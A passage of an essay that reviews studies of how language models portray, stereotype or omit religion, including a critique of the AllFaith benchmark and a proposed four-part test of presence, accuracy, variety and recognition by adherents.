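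Wang and colleagues tested whether models sounded more like members of a group or like outsiders imitating them. For the question of what it is like to belong to the group in America today, they compared four models on six measures, giving 24 comparisons per group. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The researchers call this misportrayal. For example, when asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. They found no such effect when the task was to label messages as toxic or rewrite them positively.

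They also found flattening, meaning that the models' answers varied less than people's, for nearly every model, group and measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, helped a little, but GPT-4 began producing gibberish before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

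Wang and colleagues trace both problems to training. People rarely state their identity in what they write online, so text that names a group often comes from people outside it. Training also rewards a model for producing the most likely text, which favours the majority view within a group.

The study covered no religions, and its models are old. If the explanation is right, though, the problem should be worse for some traditions than others. Catholics have published an enormous amount as Catholics, so a model has far more insiders to learn from for Catholicism than for Haitian Vodou.

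### How wording changes a persona

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested whether better prompts could help. They had five open models write self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender. They then looked for marked words, which appear significantly more often for one group than for a reference group of White or male personas.

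The prompts didn't mention religion, but "faith" was among the ten most frequent marked words for both Middle Eastern women and Middle Eastern men, and "muslim" was on the men's list. The descriptions conflated a region with a religion, which misrepresents Coptic Christians, secular Iranians, and Muslims who would start a profile with their job or football club.

The researchers tried nine types of prompt, combining three ways of assigning the role with three ways of indicating identity. A prompt could tell the model "You are a Hispanic woman", ask it to think about such a woman in the third person, or have it continue an interview in which she had already answered questions about herself. It could state her identity in ordinary words, list it as in a survey form, or only hint at it with a name such as "Ms. Garcia". Interviews and names produced the fewest marked words. One model wrote 98.8%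 of the self-descriptions in a language other than English when asked to think of a Hispanic persona, but none in the interview format.

Names are a poor way to indicate religion, since a man called Muhammad may be an atheist, and no surname identifies someone as a Shafi'i. The models also misidentified some surnames common among Black Americans as those of French residents. The interview format looks easier to adapt, because the persona can state her religion along with her age and job, but Lutz and colleagues didn't test that.

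They argue that self-descriptions shouldn't differ by race or gender alone. That standard is reasonable for those categories, but it also needs adapting for religion, because many devout people mention their faith when they describe themselves. If a tester penalised every religious word, a Muslim persona would score best by never mentioning Islam.

### Religion in financial advice

The same difficulty affects *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, by Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026). They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for short emails from a financial adviser to a client about buying shares, a house or life insurance. Adviser and client could each be Christian, Muslim, Hindu or of no stated religion, which gave 16 pairings. Three researchers ran every prompt in mid-2025 and collected 432 emails.

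Only 12–18% of the emails had no religious framing, depending on the model and the decision. This overstates how often the models stayed neutral, because one pairing in 16 was a control that named no religion and always produced a neutral email. Without the controls, the neutral share falls to about 7% for Gemini, 9% for ChatGPT and 13% for Grok.

Khan and colleagues call the religious framing bias, but asking for an email from a Christian adviser to a Muslim client implies that religion matters, and a human ghostwriter would probably write with that in mind. Some of the framing could also be useful. They counted "halal" as an explicit sign of bias, although a Muslim who avoids interest needs to know whether an investment is halal.

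Their most worrying result is that when the prompt didn't state the client's religion, the email invoked the adviser's faith in 21 of 27 combinations of model, decision and religious adviser. The researchers take this to mean that the models assumed the client shared that faith. That may go too far, since a Hindu adviser can mention dharma without thinking his client is a Hindu, though few clients would expect to see it mentioned in an email about life insurance.

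### The AllFaith benchmark

Omission is harder to test because every answer leaves out most of what could be said. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, which the computer scientist David Wingate and colleagues published in May 2026, introduced the AllFaith benchmark to test for it. The work comes from CEFE-AI, a consortium of four American religious universities. According to a podcast transcript on Sinai and Synapses, the idea for the consortium came from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

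The benchmark has 150 questions that don't mention religion, such as how to save a marriage from infidelity. Wingate and colleagues asked 27 models each question once, with no system prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each answer 1 if it made any reference to religious ideas, practices or leaders, and 0 if it didn't. The average score was 0.084, so about one answer in 12 mentioned religion.

For comparison, 1,125 American adults rated questions from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes") on whether they would expect religion in an answer. Across a larger pool of 343 questions, the correlation between people's expectations and how often models mentioned religion was 0.257, so expectations accounted for about 7% of the variation (0.257 squared).

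The 0.084 is less trustworthy than the correlation because the researchers kept only the 150 questions with the greatest mismatch between people and models. If people expect more religion than models supply on five of ten questions and less on the other five, a tester who keeps only the first five will find a large gap, even though the models are right on average. The 0.084 therefore describes a set of hard cases, not the advice people usually get. The correlation avoids this problem because it covers all 343 questions, but it was bound to be fairly low when most of the human averages were near the middle of the scale and most of the model scores were near zero.

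The way the questions were chosen affects both results. Most came from real ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers used language models to select those for which a good answer would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. This comes close to assuming what the benchmark was supposed to find out. The partners supplied the remaining questions. Of the final 150, 26 came from Latter-day Saint materials, more than from Jewish, Protestant and Catholic sources combined, and none came from a Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist organisation.

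The survey has problems beyond its American sample. Participants read that the questions might come up "in conversation between two ordinary people", so they weren't saying what they wanted from a chatbot. The average rating was about 3, which meant "maybe". From this, Brigham Young University claimed in its press statement that most people expect religious perspectives in such answers.

The scoring rewards token mentions. A presentation by CEFE-AI (2026) includes a long answer about happiness that got the top score because it referred to Buddhism. The reference is both token and stereotyped, since it takes up half a sentence and uses Buddhism and Stoicism only to represent the peace that comes when craving quiets down. A developer could add "Some people also find prayer helpful" to the end of every answer and raise the average score from 0.084 to 1.

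The judge also seems to have missed religious content in some answers. The researchers' example of an answer with no religious content recommends talking to a "spiritual advisor".

### Whether grief scores high or low

Wingate and colleagues contradict themselves about grief. They write in the abstract and conclusion that models bring up religion for abstract questions about death or meaning but neglect it for practical troubles such as grief, yet they report in the results that grief was one of the higher-scoring themes.

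The consortium's figures, as Axios reported them, support the second version:

| Theme | People expecting religion | Model answers mentioning it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% | 43 points |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% | 45 points |
| Personal ethics | 45% | 5% | 40 points |

The models' rates ranged from 5% to 16% across themes, with grief the highest. The other version may describe the pool of 343, because the discussion uses different categories that seem to come from that pool. Keeping only the worst mismatches would have removed many abstract questions on which models did mention religion. Neither version is reliable, because the final benchmark has only ten questions about grief, and a single question on which every model mentioned religion would account for 10 of the 16 percentage points.

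Despite all this, the basic finding that chatbots seldom bring up religion unprompted is probably right. Kadous and Olsen found something similar with different questions. When a dilemma gave no hint of Islam, general models cited the Qur'an or hadith in 0–4% of their first answers.

It is debatable whether that silence is a fault. On the podcast, Wingate argued that secular rationalism isn't neutral, and that a model could offer to discuss religious perspectives. Such an offer would be kind to the widow and would barely inconvenience an atheist. But the benchmark also includes the question "How old is the universe?", which "about 13.8 billion years" answers completely. The host, DZ Kalman, worried more broadly that the consortium treats religion as a special interest seeking better treatment rather than as a voice for humanity as a whole.

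### When more religion means more stereotyping

The easiest way to fix omission is to tell a model more about the user's religion or ask it for more religious content. When told that the user was a practising Muslim, Kadous and Olsen's general models cited scripture in 64–98% of answers to the same neutral dilemmas. Many practising Muslims, though, would not want a verse with nearly every piece of advice about a difficult colleague. The financial emails changed in much the same way when the prompt named a religion.

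One version of Grok mentioned religion unusually often and scored highest on the AllFaith benchmark. But according to BYU, Grok had the strongest biases in the consortium's test of advice about conversion, favouring Catholics and Protestants and being negative about Jehovah's Witnesses, Baha'is and Hindus. A developer who chose a model by its AllFaith score would therefore have picked the one that treated religions least evenly in the conversion test.

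*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) describes a test that compares a model's response to someone thinking of moving from religion A to religion B with its response to someone considering the reverse. The paper leaves open whether the differences amount to bias, because religions differ in how open they are to new members, how much they require of them and how exclusive they are. Wingate called the unevenness indefensible on the podcast, but the paper's caution seems wiser. For example, a model could accurately warn that Jehovah's Witnesses often shun former members, but a vague warning about "cults" would be prejudice.

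The evidence for a trade-off is indirect, because none of these studies increased the religious content of a set of answers and measured stereotyping before and after. Kadous and Olsen's results are some evidence against it. All seven general models gave better advice when told the user's faith, scoring 0.34–0.60 higher on a scale from −1 to +1. However, AI judges assigned those scores, and no panel of scholars has reviewed them yet.

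A likely explanation is that a bare label such as "Muslim" makes a model rely on its most common associations, while details give it more specific information to use. Cheng and colleagues' finding about specific topics is consistent with this. If this explanation is right, developers can reduce omission without adding much caricature, provided they give the model more than a label.

### Letting adherents judge

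Nobody seems to have published a study in which a model speaks as a Sikh and Sikhs judge whether they recognise themselves. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) comes fairly close by comparing survey participants' answers with those of models role-playing them from their profiles. The models matched the participants' initial confidence in religious beliefs. But when a trusted expert called the mechanism behind a belief "a mystery", the participants became less confident and the models did not. A test of stated beliefs alone would have missed this difference. A good portrayal also has to include how believers doubt, argue and change their minds.

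Adherents can also misjudge descriptions of their own tradition. *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (2025) asked people how well known various stereotypes were. For their own nationality, they rated positive stereotypes 4.27 out of 5 on average and negative ones 3.51. Religious judges might likewise approve a flattering caricature, such as the Buddhist who is never angry. A panel therefore needs dissenters and members of different schools. It also helps to ask each judge whether fellow believers they disagree with would recognise themselves in the description.

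### A combined test

A sensible test plan would measure presence, accuracy, variety and recognition by adherents. Four invented models show why one measure isn't enough:

| Model | Presence | Accuracy | Variety | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentions religion | Fails | Nothing to check | Nothing to check | Believers are missing |
| Adds a line about prayer to every answer | Full marks on AllFaith | True but empty | Fails | Fails |
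| Makes every Muslim quote the Qur'an | Passes | Passes, if the quotations are real | Fails | Fails with many Muslims |
| Gives every Muslim the Hanafi view | Passes | Passes for Hanafis | Fails | Passes with Hanafis only |

**Presence.** The tester draws questions at random from real conversations and keeps them all, however the models answer. Some should have nothing to do with religion, such as how to fix a tap. People from several countries, religious and not, say whether they would want a chatbot to bring up religion in response to each question. The tester then reports two rates: how often the model mentions religion when most people want it to, and how often it does so when they don't. A model that added a line about prayer to every answer would score perfectly on the first rate and terribly on the second. Each question should run once with no information about the user and once with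 the user's religion stated.

Someone who knows the relevant school checks every religious claim and quotation for accuracy. Short summaries need particular care. Wadsworth's *AI and Benchmarks* describes a webinar at which Michael Graham of the Keller Center complained that answers giving each religion about 100 words create "the illusion of religious literacy". At the same webinar, Wingate noted that accuracy tests are harder to write for Hinduism and Buddhism, where a single correct answer is often hard to find. For such questions, the checker can ask whether the model attributes each view to people who hold it. Testers also need to repeat the check for every new model, because accuracy on the consortium's 1,300 questions about Latter-day Saint history and doctrine sometimes fell sharply from one version to the next.

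To test for variety, the tester has the model answer one specific question 100 times as members of the same tradition, and asks 100 real members the same question. The tester then compares the two sets of answers for their range of opinions and for what people disagree about. Random differences in phrasing don't count as variety, and a balance between schools isn't enough if every Hanafi sounds the same. The questions should include some about ordinary life, where a believer may not mention religion at all.

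In a recognition test, adherents read pairs of answers, one by a member of their tradition and one by the model, and guess which is which. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a similar test in 2011 for people who claim to understand their political opponents. If the model is convincing, judges will be right about half the time. With 200 independent guesses, anything between 43% and 57% is consistent with chance. Adding imitations by outsiders, as Wang and colleagues did, shows whether the model does better than they do. Judges should also see how the persona responds to an objection.

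If the four results are averaged, a perfect score for presence could hide the fact that a model invented scripture. It is better to set a minimum score for each measure and publish the results by tradition, along with the number of judges from each school.

Recognition is the only part of the testing that always needs people, and it needn't be expensive. Thirty pairs of answers for each of 20 traditions, with five judges per pair, come to 3,000 judgements. At five minutes each, that is 250 hours, or $3,000 at the $12 an hour that Wang and colleagues paid. Finding the judges would be harder, particularly in small communities whose members have other priorities.
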